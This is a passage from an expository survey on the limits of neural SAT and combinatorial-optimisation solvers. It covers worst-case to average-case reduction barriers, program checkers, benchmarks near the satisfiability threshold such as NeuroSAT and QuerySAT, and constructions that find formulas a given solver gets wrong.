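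Nareddy and Mishra (2025), in *New Techniques for Constructing Rare-Case Hard Functions*, use a related polynomial that counts certificates. For any α > 0, they use SAT to build a function that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm computes correctly on even a fraction 1/n^α of inputs, unless such algorithms can solve every NP problem. A solver with a modest score on that function could therefore be used to decide all formulas. But as far as anyone knows, the function is much harder than SAT, and a good score on random formulas doesn't show that a solver would do well on it.

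Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that no NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. Non-adaptive reductions, the most natural kind, choose all their queries before receiving any answers, as the random line does.

Their proof turns the reduction into a way to verify that a formula φ is unsatisfiable. Suppose the reduction makes k = 10 queries. We run it 9k³ = 9,000 times on φ with fresh random bits and send the resulting 90,000 formulas to a prover, which has unlimited computing power but may lie. The prover must give a satisfying assignment for every formula it calls satisfiable, so it can lie only by calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

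We can catch a prover who does this often. The distribution of each query depends only on the length of φ, so a short advice string can contain the expected number of satisfiable formulas among the 9,000 first queries, among the 9,000 second queries, and so on. For each of the ten positions, we count the queries the prover reports as satisfiable, and we reject if any count is more than 600 below its expected value. If φ is satisfiable, a successful prover has to lie at least once in practically every run, or about 9,000 times in total, so the lies must lower at least one of the ten counts by about 900. To escape rejection, the true number of satisfiable queries at that position would have to exceed its expected value by about 300, which is more than six standard deviations and has a probability below 1 in 400 million.

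Unsatisfiable formulas would thus have short proofs that we could check with the help of advice, which would make the hierarchy collapse. The argument doesn't apply to the permanent, because nobody knows of short certificates for its value. Feigenbaum and Fortnow even show that some larger classes, including PSPACE (the problems solvable with polynomial memory), have complete problems that are random self-reducible.

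A reduction of their type must make queries whose distribution is the same for all formulas of one length. A corrector might not need this property, as long as its queries usually avoid the solver's errors. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) covers such correctors too. A self-corrector here is a procedure that decides every instance correctly by querying a solver, and it must work with any solver whose error rate is at most δ under some distribution D. The paper proves that if an NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive self-corrector for a samplable D, with δ = 1/poly(n), then the polynomial hierarchy again collapses to the third level. The same holds if the solver handles a different NP problem, outputs certificates or inverts a one-way function.

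So whatever generator we use to test a neural SAT solver, no non-adaptive correction procedure can extend a good score to all formulas, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The theorem applies only to procedures that work for every solver with a low enough error rate, not to one that analyses the weights of a particular network. It also doesn't show that the solver fails on the other formulas.

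The result also doesn't cover most adaptive correctors, which choose later queries based on earlier answers. Feigenbaum and Fortnow ruled out adaptive self-reductions only when the number of queries grows at most logarithmically with the input length. With more rounds, one false answer can change all the queries that follow, and the counts no longer reveal it.

Impagliazzo (2011), in *Relativized Separations of Worst-Case and Average-Case Complexities for NP*, notes that an indirect proof without a reduction, or a worst-case assumption stronger than the hardness of NP, could also get around these barriers. But he also constructs an oracle relative to which every NP problem is easy on average while some need exponential-size circuits in the worst case, so most standard proof techniques can't establish the link between worst-case and average-case hardness either. Ilango and Lombardi's obfuscation-based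 construction relies on extra assumptions. It yields a specially constructed distribution, so it doesn't help us interpret scores on ordinary benchmarks.

### Program checkers

A self-corrector relies on a measured error rate. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checkers, which do not need one. *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT* (Mahmoody and Xiao, 2009) defines a checker for a problem as an efficient randomised program C that receives an instance x and can query a solver P. If P is correct on all instances, C outputs the right answer for x with high probability. If P is wrong on x, then with high probability C outputs either "error" or the right answer.

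With a checker, a user can find out whether to trust one answer without assuming anything about the solver. But the checker may reject a solver that is right 99% of the time, even on an instance the solver answers correctly, because a checker only has to accept solvers that never err.

The permanent has a checker. Blum and Kannan asked whether SAT has one too, and the question was still open twenty years later, when Mahmoody and Xiao revised their paper in 2010. They report no widely held belief either way. The easy half of the task is checking P when it outputs "satisfiable". C can fix the variables one at a time with P's help and test the resulting assignment. If the assignment fails, P has made a mistake somewhere.

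The difficulty is in checking "unsatisfiable" answers. Blum and Kannan showed that a problem has a checker of this kind exactly when a prover can convince us of both "yes" and "no" answers while answering only questions about that same problem. The prover must behave like a fixed program, whose answers don't depend on our random choices. A well-known interactive proof can show that a formula is unsatisfiable, but its prover has to count satisfying assignments, which a SAT solver may be unable to do.

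The earlier barriers leave open whether SAT has an adaptive corrector. Mahmoody and Xiao proved that even an adaptive worst-case to average-case reduction for SAT would give SAT a checker, provided the checker may use advice. This is weaker evidence against such correctors than a collapse of the hierarchy would be, since SAT may well have a checker. But finding such a corrector would be progress on whether SAT has a checker, a question that resisted two decades of work. According to *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000), NP-complete problems are checkable in a broader sense if there is a special type of proof that is infeasible, though not impossible, to fake.

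### Lattices and logarithms

Some problems in NP have the property that SAT seems to lack. One is the discrete logarithm, which served above as a candidate one-way function. To find the x for which 2ˣ leaves the remainder 3 when divided by 11, we can pick a random exponent, say 5, and multiply 3 by 2⁵. The product, 96, leaves the remainder 8, which is a uniformly random instance. If a solver correctly answers 3, because 2³ = 8, we subtract 5 and get −2, which is equivalent to 8 because the powers repeat after ten steps. We can confirm this answer by checking that 2⁸ = 256 leaves the remainder 3. Being able to check answers makes correction much easier than for the permanent. A solver that is right on only 1% of random instances will solve any given instance after about 100 tries on average, each with a new random exponent.

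Lattice problems come closer to NP-hardness. A lattice is the set of all sums of integer multiples of n given vectors, and the shortest vector problem asks for the shortest non-zero vector in it. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that an algorithm that solves this problem well on average, for a certain samplable distribution of lattices, can be turned into one that solves an approximate version on every lattice. A good score on Ajtai's distribution would therefore support a worst-case claim about getting within a stated factor of the optimum.

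That factor is probably too large for the problem to be NP-hard. Mahmoody and Xiao consider the task of telling lattices with a vector no longer than d from lattices whose shortest vector is longer than γ·d. They report that this is NP-hard for any constant γ, but that all the one-way functions researchers had built from the problem needed γ above √(n/log n), which grows with n. They prove that for γ this large, even an adaptive randomised reduction from SAT to the problem would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse to its second level, which is thought unlikely.

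Bogdanov and Trevisan note that Ajtai's reduction and its successors are adaptive, so an improved version that reaches an approximation factor for which the problem is NP-hard wouldn't contradict their theorem. For now, the reductions show only that random instances are as hard as the worst cases of a problem that may itself be easy. Impagliazzo suggests that the self-reducibility of such problems may even be a sign that they have efficient algorithms.

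## Tests on larger instances and near the hardness threshold

No known procedure turns a good average score on SAT into correctness on every formula. Researchers therefore test neural solvers on formulas larger or harder than those in the training set. The hard formulas usually come from a narrow band of random formulas in which satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases are about equally common.

### Where random formulas are hard

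To draw a random 3-SAT formula with N variables and M clauses, we pick three different variables for each clause and negate each of them with probability 1/2. A fixed assignment satisfies such a clause with probability 7/8. If α = M/N is the number of clauses per variable, the expected number of satisfying assignments is

2ᴺ · (7/8)^(αN)

For clause-to-variable ratios α above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, the average number of satisfying assignments tends to zero as formulas grow, so nearly all large formulas are unsatisfiable. The switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable actually happens at a lower ratio, about 4.267. At that ratio, a formula with 100 variables still has about 230,000 satisfying assignments on average, because a few formulas have very many solutions while many others have none.

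The value 4.267 comes from statistical physics calculations that are not fully rigorous. Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun have proved that K-SAT, the version with K items per clause, has a sharp threshold when K is large.

In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that conventional solvers took longest near this threshold. Well below it, solutions are so common that a simple search finds one. Well above it, a solver reaches a contradiction after setting only a few variables. Near the threshold, it may set many variables before an early mistake leads to a contradiction.

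Formulas near the threshold also make a good test because the number of clauses doesn't reveal the answer. On a mixture of large formulas with α = 3 and α = 6, a program could score almost 100% by counting clauses. In *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems*, Zdeborová (2008) notes that people see random problems as either extremely hard, because they have no obvious structure to exploit, or extremely simple, because probability theory describes them so well. Both views have some truth. We know a lot about typical random formulas, but the evidence that they are hard comes only from how existing algorithms perform on them.

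### Clusters of solutions

Physicists explain the difficulty by how the solutions are arranged. With few clauses, we can get from almost any solution to almost any other by changing a few variables at a time, and every assignment along the way is also a solution. With more clauses, the solutions split into exponentially many clusters. Moving between clusters then requires changing a fixed fraction of the variables and passing through assignments that violate some clauses.

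*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the critical ratios, α. In 4-SAT, the solutions split into clusters at α = 9.38. From 9.547, a few clusters contain most of the solutions, and at 9.931 the solutions disappear. In 3-SAT, the first two changes both happen at 3.86, and the clusters form differently.

A search that changes one variable at a time can get stuck in this landscape at an assignment that violates a few clauses but that no small change improves. Some variables may also be frozen, meaning they have the same value in every solution of a cluster. A solver that sets a frozen variable wrongly can't repair the mistake without leaving the cluster. Zdeborová suggests that frozen variables are connected with hardness, and she used this idea to design "locked" problems that are even harder for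 algorithms than random SAT.

Good algorithms solve 3-SAT formulas far beyond α = 3.86, so clustering alone doesn't make search fail. According to Skenderi and colleagues, conventional algorithms solve typical 3-SAT formulas quite close to the satisfiability threshold, but existing methods seem unable to get very close when clauses have four or more items. Both problems are NP-hard, but random 3-SAT is a milder test of search. Most earlier work on neural solvers used only 3-SAT or graph colouring with three colours, which is a similarly mild test.

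### NeuroSAT

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) introduced NeuroSAT, the best-known early neural SAT solver, in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*.

1. It turns the formula into a graph with one node for each clause and two for each variable, one for the variable and one for its negation. A link connects a clause to each item in it. The formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) becomes a graph with three clause nodes, six item nodes and six links.
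2. Each node holds a list of numbers. All clause nodes start with the same list, and so do all item nodes.
3. Each clause node adds up messages from its items, and a small trained network uses the sum to update the clause's numbers.
4. Each item node adds up messages from the clauses that contain it, looks at the numbers of its own negation, and updates its numbers with a second trained network.
5. After many rounds of steps 3 and 4, a third network turns each item's numbers into a vote. The average vote is the prediction of whether the formula is satisfiable.

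NeuroSAT applies the same small networks at every node and in every round, so it can process a formula of any size for any number of rounds. Renumbering the variables also has no effect on it, so it avoids one weakness of the generated programs that Koganti and colleagues tested.

The training formulas came in pairs. The generator added random clauses until an exact solver found the formula unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable again. *NNgSAT* (2020), which uses NeuroSAT in attacks on locked circuits, describes the two formulas as differing in a single bit. A network can't tell them apart by counting clauses or occurrences of each variable. The generator therefore avoids the kind of clue that probably spoiled the query-containment data.

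NeuroSAT was trained with only the labels "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable". But when it predicted "satisfiable", the numbers at the item nodes often fell into two groups, and setting one group to true gave a satisfying assignment. Selsam and colleagues reported that NeuroSAT could solve formulas "substantially larger and more difficult" than its training formulas by running more rounds. Although trained only on random formulas, it also solved formulas encoding four other problems on small random graphs, including colouring and clique detection. They added that it couldn't compete with the best conventional solvers.

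These results rule out the idea that NeuroSAT had merely memorised features of formulas of one size. But solving some larger formulas is compatible with a success rate that falls steadily as they grow. The reported transfer also concerns only small graphs. (Others have since searched for formulas that make NeuroSAT fail.)

In *Learning to Solve Circuit-SAT*, Amizadeh et al. (2019) trained a network directly to find satisfying assignments and reported that it did better than NeuroSAT on instances unlike its training data.

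QuerySAT, from 2022, also trains without labels. Its network gives each variable a number between 0 and 1. For the clause (a ∨ ¬b ∨ c), the training program computes

V = 1 − (1 − a) · b · (1 − c)

and adds −ln V to a penalty. If a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, then V = 0.99 and the penalty is only 0.01. If a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the clause is false and the penalty is infinite. The total is zero only if the assignment satisfies every clause. QuerySAT also computes this penalty for a trial assignment in every round and feeds the result back into the network, so it can correct its guess as it goes.

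### Early doubts about routes and independent sets

In 2022, Chaitanya Joshi and colleagues studied neural route planners in *Learning the travelling salesperson problem requires rethinking generalization*. The planners came close to conventional solvers when trained and tested on very small maps, but they didn't generalize to larger maps of practical size.

The maximum independent set problem asks for the largest set of points in a graph with no links between them. In 2022, Maximilian Böther and colleagues re-implemented a well-known solver in which a graph neural network guides a tree search. Replacing the network's output with random numbers did not make the solutions worse, so the good results came from the conventional parts of the program. In another solver they tested, the network did contribute.

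The same year, Martin Schuetz and colleagues proposed a "physics-inspired" graph neural network and reported that it matched or beat existing solvers on graphs with up to millions of points. Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi replied that a simple greedy algorithm found much better independent sets and ran about 10,000 times faster on the largest graphs. They also argued that such claims would remain unreliable until researchers agreed on a benchmark of truly hard instances. Both were among the researchers who published such a benchmark in 2026.

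### A benchmark around the threshold

Skenderi and colleagues generated random 3-SAT formulas at 21 clause-to-variable ratios from α = 3 to 5, and 4-SAT formulas at 21 ratios from 8 to 10. The training formulas have 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 variables. For 3-SAT, each size and ratio has 1,600 training formulas and 400 test formulas, which gives 168,000 and 42,000 in total. The 4-SAT sets are half as large. A further test set contains formulas with 512 to 16,384 variables. The benchmark also includes colouring problems with three and five colours.

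Every method has to find a satisfying assignment. This avoids the error of some earlier networks, which gave only yes-or-no answers and declared some graphs colourable with fewer colours than they need.

The researchers retrained NeuroSAT to output assignments, either by reproducing solutions from the exact solver CaDiCaL or by minimising the same penalty as QuerySAT. Minimising the penalty worked far better, so they used that version for all comparisons. A likely reason is that CaDiCaL returns only one of a formula's solutions, the same labelling problem that Kotary and colleagues met in scheduling.

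Two conventional methods serve as the main comparison. Focused Metropolis search picks a random violated clause and a random variable in it, and flips the variable if this doesn't increase the number of violated clauses. In 3-SAT, it makes a flip that would add one violated clause with probability 0.37, and one that would add two with probability 0.37². Simulated annealing can pick any variable, and as the run goes on, it becomes less likely to accept a flip that adds violated clauses.

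All methods get more steps for larger formulas. The two neural solvers run for 2N rounds, so a formula with 1,024 variables gets 2,048 rounds. The table shows the percentage of solvable test formulas that each method solved.

| Method | 3-SAT, 16–256 variables | 3-SAT, 512 and 1,024 | 4-SAT, 16–256 variables | 4-SAT, 512 and 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5 | 71.1 | 47.5 | 15.3 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4 | 89.6 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
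| Simulated annealing | 98.8 | 95.3 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98 | 99.8 | 95.2 | 98.6 |

A formula counts as "solvable" here if at least one tested method, including a much longer run of focused Metropolis search, found a solution. The scores exclude satisfiable formulas that every method missed, so they are upper limits on the share of satisfiable formulas solved. The larger 4-SAT set has 8,000 formulas with ratios below the threshold, but the methods together solved only 7,799 formulas in the whole set, leaving at least 201 below the threshold unsolved. Some of these may be unsatisfiable, since the threshold is exact only for infinitely large formulas. Even if all 201 had solutions, the score of focused Metropolis search would fall only to about 96%, and the ranking would not change.

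The scores also average over easy and hard ratios. The 4-SAT ratios start at 81% of their threshold, compared with 70% for 3-SAT, so part of the drop from 3-SAT to 4-SAT may come from the choice of ratios. Skenderi and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the highest ratio at which each method still works on very large formulas. They plot the success rate against the ratio α for several formula sizes. The curves get steeper as the formulas get larger, and the point where they cross is an estimate of where the method fails.

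| Method | Fails at α in 3-SAT | Share of threshold | Fails at α in 4-SAT | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | 89% | at most about 8.1 | 82% |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 96% | 9.1 | 92% |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 96% | 9.5 | 96% |
| Survey propagation | 4.2 | 98% | 9.7 | 98% |
| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 98% | 9.8 | 99% |

Like NeuroSAT, survey propagation passes messages between clauses and variables, but physicists derived its update rules by hand. It repeatedly assigns a value to the variable that the messages constrain most strongly.

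On this measure, QuerySAT is as good as simulated annealing in 3-SAT and clearly worse in 4-SAT, so a test on 3-SAT alone would not have shown the difference. The conventional methods get about equally close to the threshold in both problems. The estimates for the neural solvers are less certain because Skenderi and colleagues scored them only up to 1,024 variables, and a significant change in the trend beyond that size would alter the result.

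The neural solvers did worse even though they ran longer. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables and α = 4.1, NeuroSAT took 15 seconds on average and QuerySAT 134, compared with less than 2 seconds for focused Metropolis search. These times exclude training, which took NeuroSAT about 37 minutes for each pass through the 3-SAT data. The results therefore show that neither network is even a useful heuristic for random formulas of this kind.

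### What a falling score refutes

NeuroSAT's score on 4-SAT fell from 47.5% to 15.3% on larger formulas, even though it had more rounds for them. A general procedure for finding solutions would have kept working at sizes just above those in training, so the network had not learned one that works within 2N rounds. Simulated annealing lost only about one point on larger formulas at the same ratios, and focused Metropolis search gained three, so these formulas are not harder for every method.

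When the network failed on the larger 4-SAT formulas, its assignments violated only 0.09% of the clauses on average, or about six out of 7,000. Errors this small can account for the whole drop in its success rate. Suppose each clause independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being violated. At nine clauses per variable, the assignment satisfies every clause about 63% of the time with 256 variables, but only 16% of the time with 1,024. A network can therefore be excellent at satisfying as many clauses as possible but poor at finding an assignment that satisfies all of them.

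A drop in performance on larger instances does not show that NP-hardness is the cause, because it can also occur on problems solvable in polynomial time. In *GraphBench*, Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate seven classic polynomial-time graph algorithms. The networks did well on graphs like those in training, but performance on larger and differently distributed graphs was "not perfectly achieved".

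QuerySAT's 3-SAT score fell only slightly on the larger formulas, from 92.4% to 89.6%. This supports the claim that it solves about nine in ten such formulas with up to 1,024 variables. The result also gives some reason to expect similar scores at slightly larger sizes, since the network applies the same rules to every node whatever the size. It doesn't guarantee similar scores at 16,384 variables, and the score doesn't carry over to other problems. When Skenderi and colleagues trained QuerySAT on three-colouring problems translated into SAT, it solved 63% of the solvable ones at the training sizes and only 22% at the larger sizes. They had to rewrite the program because the original code didn't work on these formulas, so some of the drop may come from the new version.

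Training the networks on formulas with 1,024 variables would be the most direct way to tell whether they do worse on large formulas because of the size itself or because they never trained on formulas that large. But Skenderi and colleagues write that training takes a reasonable time only up to about 256 variables. A drop in performance beyond the training sizes therefore refutes the claim that these trained networks work at every size, but it doesn't show what the same designs could do with more training compute.

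### Barriers for local methods, and what more time can do

There is also a theoretical reason to expect graph networks to fail on large random instances. If a network runs for T rounds regardless of the graph's size, its output at each node depends only on the part of the graph within T steps of that node.

In 2023, David Gamarnik used this to prove a limit for graph networks on problems such as the maximum independent set. His proof starts with a random graph and replaces its links one at a time until none of the originals remain. Each replacement affects the output only near the changed links, so the network's solution changes gradually. The last solution has little overlap with the first, so the solutions in between must pass through every intermediate degree of overlap with the first. But many random problems have the overlap gap property, which means that two very good solutions are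 either nearly the same or very different, even if they belong to different graphs in such a sequence. The network's solution therefore wasn't very good for at least one graph in the sequence.

In random graphs with many edges per vertex, the best local algorithms find independent sets only about half as large as the maximum, and simple greedy algorithms do about as well.

The proof requires the number of rounds, T, to stay fixed as the graph grows, so, as Skenderi and colleagues point out, it doesn't apply to their tests, where T grows with N. At the sizes in their benchmark, the proof wouldn't limit the network even if T were fixed. Near the 3-SAT threshold, a variable shares clauses with about 26 others. By a rough count, three steps reach about 17,000 variables, more than the largest formula contains. So 32 rounds are more than enough for information to cross the formula, and locality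 in this strict sense can't explain NeuroSAT's failures at 256 variables.

More rounds did help. Skenderi and colleagues compared 32, 512 and 2N rounds, and found that 32 were too few for the larger formulas. Better training also closed part of the gap, as the two versions of NeuroSAT show. The physics-inspired network of Schuetz and colleagues also improved considerably on three-colouring, after a later version fed the network's output back into its input. It solved 92.5% of solvable graphs at up to 256 points, compared with 90.3% for simulated annealing. On graphs with 512 and 1,024 points, the network dropped to 69.9% and simulated annealing to 72.8%, while focused Metropolis search still solved 99.1%. The network has no training set and adjusts its weights anew for every graph, so its drop isn't a failure to generalise from smaller training graphs. It also lacks the main advantage of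 a trained network, which is a fast answer.

How much extra time helps depends on the distance from the threshold. Skenderi and colleagues ran focused Metropolis search without a time limit on five-colouring problems built around a hidden solution. They checked that the search didn't end up at the hidden solution, which would have suggested that the construction made the problems easier. The difficulty depends on c, the average number of links per point, and solutions disappear at c = 13.669.

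- At c = 12.5, the typical number of iterations levels off at about 3,200, however large the graph is.
- At c = 13.0, it grows roughly in proportion to N.
- At c = 13.5, it grows like exp(0.931 · N^0.415). This formula gives about 13 million iterations for 1,000 points and 3 × 10¹⁸ for 10,000.

Running longer therefore helps up to a point and then becomes hopeless within a small range of c. The recurrent version of the physics-inspired network showed a similar pattern on much easier three-colouring problems, where the training steps it needed grew like N^0.69 at c = 3.5 and N^1.31 at c = 3.86. If the required number of steps grows faster than N, any budget proportional to N will be too small once N is large enough.

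### Realistic and very large instances

Few users want to solve random formulas. In *FrontierCO*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected instances of eight optimisation problems from competitions and public libraries, including routes with up to 10 million cities and independent sets in graphs with up to 8 million points. The "easy" instances were once difficult, but the best conventional solvers now handle them. The "hard" ones are still open or take very long to solve. They tested 16 machine-learning approaches, each for up to an hour per instance.

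The score is the primal gap, usually computed as |c − c*| / max(|c|, |c*|), where c is the cost of the method's solution and c* is the best known cost. A tour twice as long as the best known one therefore has a gap of 50%. A method that finds no valid solution, or runs out of time or memory before finding one, gets a gap of 100%.

LEHD, a neural route planner that builds a tour city by city, had a published gap of 0.72% on a standard benchmark of small maps. Its gap was 10% on the easy maps of Feng and colleagues, which have 1,002 to 18,512 cities, and 77% on the hard maps, which have 10,000 to 10 million. DIFUSCO, which predicts which links belong in the tour, had gaps of 4.2% on the easy maps and 69% on the hard ones. The gaps were 2.5% and 21% for SIL, a newer planner, and 0.03% and 2.9% for LKH-3, a conventional program.

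The averages of 77% and 69% combine two kinds of failure, unfinished maps and poor tours. The published means and standard deviations for the 19 hard maps fit almost exactly if LEHD and DIFUSCO each failed to finish 13 of them. On the other six, the average gap would then be about 27% for LEHD and 2% for DIFUSCO. The version of DIFUSCO in this test was trained on maps with 10,000 cities, the smallest size in the hard set. So DIFUSCO probably gave good tours near its training size and none on much larger maps, while LEHD's tours were poor even on the maps it finished.

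Separate runs used fast settings on maps of different sizes. With 1,002 cities, LKH-3 came within 0.7% of the optimum in 0.2 seconds, and LEHD came within 17% in 6 seconds. With 18,512 cities, LKH-3 came within 1.2% in 5 seconds, while LEHD took 80 minutes to come within 30%. DIFUSCO's gap from the optimum was 3.2% on a map with 15,112 cities but 33% on one with 13,509, so the arrangement of the cities must matter as well as their number. The neural planners were all trained on cities scattered evenly over a square.

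Results on other problems varied. On facility placement problems, three networks that guide a conventional solver had gaps of 3.2% to 3.5% on the easy instances. On the hard ones, all three had the same gap, 55.35%, which suggests that none improved on a common starting solution within the hour. On hard scheduling problems, a learned method came within 1.0% of the best known schedule in about a minute, while the commercial solver CPLEX came within 0.01% but used the full hour. The learned method may be the better choice for someone who needs a schedule quickly, though a fair comparison would also stop CPLEX after a minute.

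Feng and colleagues also tested whether the neural part of such solvers contributes anything. DIFUSCO improves its tours with 2-OPT, a simple method. On the easy maps, 2-OPT alone had a gap of 20%, compared with 4.2% for the two combined. On facility placement, using a network to guide the solver SCIP halved the gap from 6.5% to 3.2%. The networks clearly helped, but better conventional programs still had gaps close to zero (LKH-3 on the maps and Gurobi on facility placement).

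Three of the methods use a language model to write a conventional program. Two of these programs beat the best conventional solver, with gaps of 6.5% compared to the solver's 6.7% on hard delivery routes, and 1.3% compared to 1.5% on easy independent sets. Both differences are small relative to the variation between instances. On the hard travelling salesman maps, the generated programs had gaps of 32% to 38%.

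Most neural route planners have handled only points on a flat map, where cities close to each other tend to be neighbours in the best tour. Feng and colleagues also tried real instances in which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. A recent network designed for such problems had a gap of 1.4% on instances with 131 cities, but 15.5% on those with 323 to 932 cities, where LKH-3's gap was 0.08%.

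Feng and colleagues found a similar contrast in the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the lowest-weight network that connects a given set of points and may use extra points as junctions. A graph network quickly learned to predict the junctions when the points lay on a map, but made no progress during training when the graphs were hypercubes with slightly varied edge weights. They conclude that such networks rely on local structure and can't capture global structure. But a network that only passes messages between neighbours can barely distinguish the points of a hypercube, and the graph may also have many nearly equal solutions, which makes the labels inconsistent. Either could prevent learning, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

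## Finding instances on which a given solver fails

A benchmark of random formulas or large maps is the same for every solver. A tester can also look for instances that one particular solver gets wrong, which is surprisingly easy in theory. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) proved in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case* that, given the code of any efficient program that fails to decide SAT, we can efficiently produce at most three formulas, at least one of which the program gets wrong.

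### Using a program's answers to locate its errors

Suppose a program, the decider, reads a formula and outputs "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" in polynomial time. The Cook–Levin construction can turn a statement into a SAT formula only if the statement has a short certificate when true. The statement "there is a formula of n bits on which the decider is wrong" may have none, so we may not be able to encode it this way and run the decider on the result. For instance, a decider that always outputs "satisfiable" errs only on unsatisfiable formulas, and nobody knows short certificates for unsatisfiability in general.

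Gutfreund and colleagues therefore first turn the decider into the usual search for a satisfying assignment, which fixes variables one at a time, and add checks for contradictory answers:

1. Run the decider on the formula. If it outputs "unsatisfiable", the search stops without an assignment.
2. Otherwise, set the next variable to true and then to false, and run the decider on both of the resulting formulas. Continue with one that it calls satisfiable.
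3. If the decider calls both of them unsatisfiable, stop and output three formulas: the one before the variable was set and the two after. At least one of the three answers is wrong.
4. When every variable has a value, check the assignment. If it satisfies the formula, output it. If not, the decider has called a false statement with no variables left "satisfiable", and the search outputs that statement as an error.

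The search never outputs a wrong assignment, so it can fail only by finding nothing for a satisfiable formula. Now consider the statement

Φₙ: there is a satisfiable formula x of n bits for which the search finds no assignment

This statement has a short certificate, namely x and an assignment that satisfies x. We can check the assignment and then run the search on x to confirm that the search fails. We can therefore write Φₙ as a SAT formula whose satisfying assignments each contain such an x.

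If P ≠ NP, the search fails at infinitely many sizes n, because it runs in polynomial time. At each of those sizes Φₙ is true, and we run the search on Φₙ itself. It has three possible outcomes:

- The search stops at contradictory answers or at a false statement without variables. It then outputs one or three formulas that include an error.
- The decider calls Φₙ unsatisfiable. Since Φₙ is satisfiable, Φₙ is itself an error.
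- The search finds an assignment for Φₙ, and we read off a satisfiable formula x that the search can't solve. We then run the search on x. Either it stops at contradictory answers, or the decider has called x unsatisfiable, which is wrong.

### Error rates, and one solver for all distributions

Turning this procedure into a samplable distribution requires formulas of a given length. Its formulas are either n bits long or as long as Φₙ, so a given length can come from two values of n. The sampler runs the procedure for both values, collects at most six formulas and outputs one at random. The decider therefore errs with probability at least 1/6 at infinitely many lengths.

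Gutfreund and colleagues proved an error rate just above 3% for randomised deciders. In *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper*, Vereshchagin (2011) noticed that their construction already gives almost 1/6 if the sampler may output formulas of varying length, and raised this to almost 1/3. His sampler runs the decider many times on each of the three formulas and records the share u of runs that give the more common answer. If u is below 2/3 for some formula, the sampler outputs that formula, because the decider errs on it at least about a third of the time whichever answer is right. Otherwise, the sampler picks one of the three with probabilities proportional to 1/(2u − 1).

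For example, if the decider gives its more common answer 80% of the time on all three formulas, the sampler picks each formula with equal probability. If the more common answer is wrong on only one formula, the error rate is (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or 40%. A decider that guesses at random errs half the time, so no sampler can guarantee an error rate above 1/2. Vereshchagin left open whether a sampler can reach 1/2.

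So no efficient solver does well on every samplable distribution unless efficient algorithms can solve every NP problem. Gutfreund and colleagues express this by saying that "Super-Heuristica" does not exist. In this world, which would join Impagliazzo's five, NP is hard in the worst case but one heuristic for SAT works on every samplable distribution. Claiming that one network will handle instances from any efficient source is therefore about as strong as claiming that it handles all instances.

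The theorem gives each solver its own distribution, so it doesn't settle whether NP is hard on average. Gutfreund and colleagues also construct a single distribution on which every polynomial-time solver errs noticeably often, but sampling from it takes slightly more than polynomial time. The theorem is consistent with Bogdanov and Trevisan's result on self-correctors, because that result concerns procedures that only query a solver, while the procedure here uses the solver's code to describe its computation step by step in Φₙ.

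### Why this is not a practical test of a network

That description of the computation makes Φₙ enormous. NeuroSAT stores 128 numbers at each node and updates them over 26 rounds. By a rough count, one run on a formula with 40 variables takes over a billion multiplications, and each multiplication takes a thousand clauses or more to encode. Encoding a single run would therefore take more than 10¹² clauses, and Φₙ has to encode a search of up to 81 runs. A network trained on formulas with at most 40 variables would probably get Φₙ wrong, but we would learn nothing from that about formulas of a useful size.

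The procedure's guarantee also holds for infinitely many sizes but not necessarily all of them, so the network might be correct at the size we care about. In principle, an exact solver could establish this by proving Φₙ unsatisfiable, which would mean that the search finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula of n bits. But Φₙ is too large for any exact solver to handle.

In the original procedure, the tester may end up with three formulas and no proof of which answer is wrong. In *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (2009), Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan removed this limitation for solvers that output assignments. Their procedure produces a formula that the solver misses, along with an assignment that satisfies it, so anyone can confirm the failure. They suggest that this could be useful because software verification relies on SAT solvers, but their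 procedure also has to feed the solver a description of the solver's own computation.

Atserias (2005), in *Non-uniform Hardness for NP via Black-Box Adversaries*, showed that if SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, the tester doesn't need the solver's code, only the ability to query the solver and a limit on its size. This suits neural networks, whose weights don't come from a short program. The tester keeps a list of formulas with known answers and considers all circuits within the size limit that agree with the list. It samples some of these circuits, combines them by majority vote and looks for a formula on which the vote is wrong. Adding this formula to the list usually excludes a constant fraction of the remaining circuits.

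The sampling and the search for a new formula involve NP questions, which the tester gives to the solver under test. Either the solver answers one of them wrong, or the list grows until it excludes every circuit within the limit, including the solver. Either way, the tester finds an error. But the questions describe circuits as large as the solver, so this method is no more practical for a real network.

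Under the same assumption, Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta proved in *Proving SAT does not have Small Circuits* that there is a small set of satisfiable formulas on which every small circuit errs at least once. The set would make a strange benchmark, because no network below a certain size could pass it. The assumption already implies that each of those networks fails on some formula, so the set would only add specific examples.

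### Contradictory answers

One step of the search takes little enough computation to use on any solver. A formula is satisfiable exactly when it is satisfiable with a chosen variable set to true or with that variable set to false. If a solver calls the formula satisfiable but calls it unsatisfiable under both settings, at least one of the three answers is wrong, and the tester can detect this without a label.

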